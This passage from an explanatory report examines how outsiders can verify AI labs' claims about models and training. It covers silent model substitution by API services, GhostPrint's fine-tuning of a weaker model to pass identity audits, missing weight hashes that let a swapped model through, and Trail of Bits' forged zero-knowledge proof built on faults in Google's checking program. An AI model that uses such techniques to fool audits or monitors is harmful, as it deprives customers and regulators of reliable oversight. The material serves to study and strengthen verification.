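Even if the audited model is what the lab claims, customers may be using a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version and an unrelated model. A fine-tuned version is a particular problem for claims about training data, because it may behave much like the audited model even though it was also trained on data the audit didn't cover.

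*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that researchers have documented silent downgrades and model switches at services that forward requests to several AI providers. A service may replace the model for only some requests, which no single answer would reveal.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test of whether a provider is serving the model it claims, using only the text of many answers from the provider. Honest providers use different settings and hidden instructions, which tend to make a whole batch of answers more or less likely under the claimed model. The test corrects for this shift and counts the answers that still look unusual. The paper evaluated it on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and six substitute models. But the tester has to run a copy of the claimed model to set the threshold, which outsiders can't do if the lab keeps the weights secret.

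Providers can also prepare for such tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites GhostPrint, a study showing that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to pass an audit that identifies models by their answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods relying only on a model's output or style are often not very robust to realistic substitution.

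Cryptography can provide stronger evidence that the model in service is the audited one. ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, requires the lab to hash the weights inside each later proof, so the auditor can confirm that they match the weights from the proof of training. FlashProve does something similar for individual answers.

A single missing hash can undo this protection. Xia and colleagues tested their own system with individual hashes removed. Without the hash of the training specification, the audit did not detect a swapped base model. It also accepted data that the lab had never committed to when the hash of each batch was missing.

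### True claims that mislead

A lab can also prove a claim that does not answer the question people care about. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit, or that a model scored below a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues stress that someone would still need to show that these limits reduce the danger, which they leave to others.

Xia and colleagues say that a passed replay audit shows only that the parts of the training run the auditor checked agree with the sealed record. It does not show that the rest of the run was correct or that the final model is good. A company that announced "independently audited training" after such an audit would be telling the truth, but many readers would assume that the auditor had checked much more.

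Claims about licences can mislead in the same way. A lab may truthfully say it holds a licence for a newspaper's archive even though the licence permits searching the articles but not training on them. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed a formal way to verify the correct use of licensed data as an open challenge.

One remedy is to let the person relying on the claim choose what is checked, as ZkAudit does, but that person still has to know what to ask. Someone who asks only about the fine-tuning data will learn nothing about copyrighted books in the pre-training data.

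### Faults in the checking program

A valid zero-knowledge proof can support a false conclusion if the program behind it has a bug. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, published in April 2026, describes such a case.

Two weeks earlier, Google had announced quantum circuits efficient enough for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption key in as little as nine minutes. Google kept the circuits secret and published zero-knowledge proofs about them. The proofs covered a program that simulated a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources it used. Trail of Bits, a security firm, then produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's results:

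| Resource | Google's circuit with fewest gates | Google's circuit with fewest qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates, a costly type of operation | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Trail of Bits used faults in Google's program to forge a proof of an improved quantum circuit. One fault left certain operations uncounted, so a circuit with about 6 million Toffoli gates appeared to have none. Another let the circuit break a rule that any real quantum computer must obey. Google's unpatched verifier accepted the forgery, and nobody could have distinguished it cryptographically from proof of a real improvement. Google has since corrected the program, and the faults do not affect Google's scientific claims.

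The cryptography correctly proved that the faulty program had produced those numbers. Secrecy made the problem worse, because an expert who could read the forged circuit would have seen that it was impossible.

The same could happen with a proof of training. If a program miscounted operations or skipped a check on its input, a lab could prove that it had obeyed a limit it had broken. Developers also have a reason to leave checks out, since each one adds to the computation needed to produce the proof. Trail of Bits thinks this is probably why Google's program lacked one of the checks. Replay software can have faults too, and an earlier version of Xia and colleagues' verifier accepted two forged records that the current version rejects.

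Publishing the program makes such faults easier to find. Trail of Bits credits its discovery entirely to Google's release of a well-documented simulator and instructions. A separately written second program can expose errors that the two do not share. Karamuk and colleagues tested parts of their protocol this way, as Anthropic's team did for FlashProve.

### Do imperfect checks create false confidence?

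People may trust a lab more after it passes a weak check than after no check at all. With Kimpson's corrupted recording, for example, an inspector would see a working monitor and no alarms. A lab that knew about such a weakness could even volunteer for the check to improve its reputation.

The reply is that a check does not have to catch every lie to discourage a lab that, as Shavit assumed, would cheat only if it could still appear compliant. Xia and colleagues express such a lab's choice as a formula. If *G* is the gain from an undetected lie, *L* the loss if the auditor detects it, and *P* the chance of detection, then lying does not pay on average when

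*L*/*G* > (1 − *P*)/*P*

When an auditor checks 10 of 200 training steps, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating to deter one bad step, 3.38 times to deter five, and 1.45 times to deter ten.

These ratios support the reply when cheating is widespread or the penalty is heavy, but less strongly when a large company tells a small lie. If the only penalty were the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, a 5% chance of detection would deter only lies worth less than about 0.16% of turnover. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty, but Xia and colleagues did not test whether their audit deters anyone. Their formula also assumes that someone can enforce the penalty.

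Checks also change what outsiders have to trust. Trail of Bits writes that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute trust" rather than eliminate it, since people must trust programming languages, compilers and proof systems instead of the opinions of scientific experts. This is an improvement if outsiders can examine the program, as they could in Google's case, because they can't examine a lab's private assurance. The objection that checks create false confidence is much stronger when the program is secret or nobody has measured how often the check fails.

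Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss a violation 30% of the time, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if both depend on the same record from the lab, one false record can cause both to miss the violation. Baker and colleagues propose largely independent layers, which would reduce this risk.
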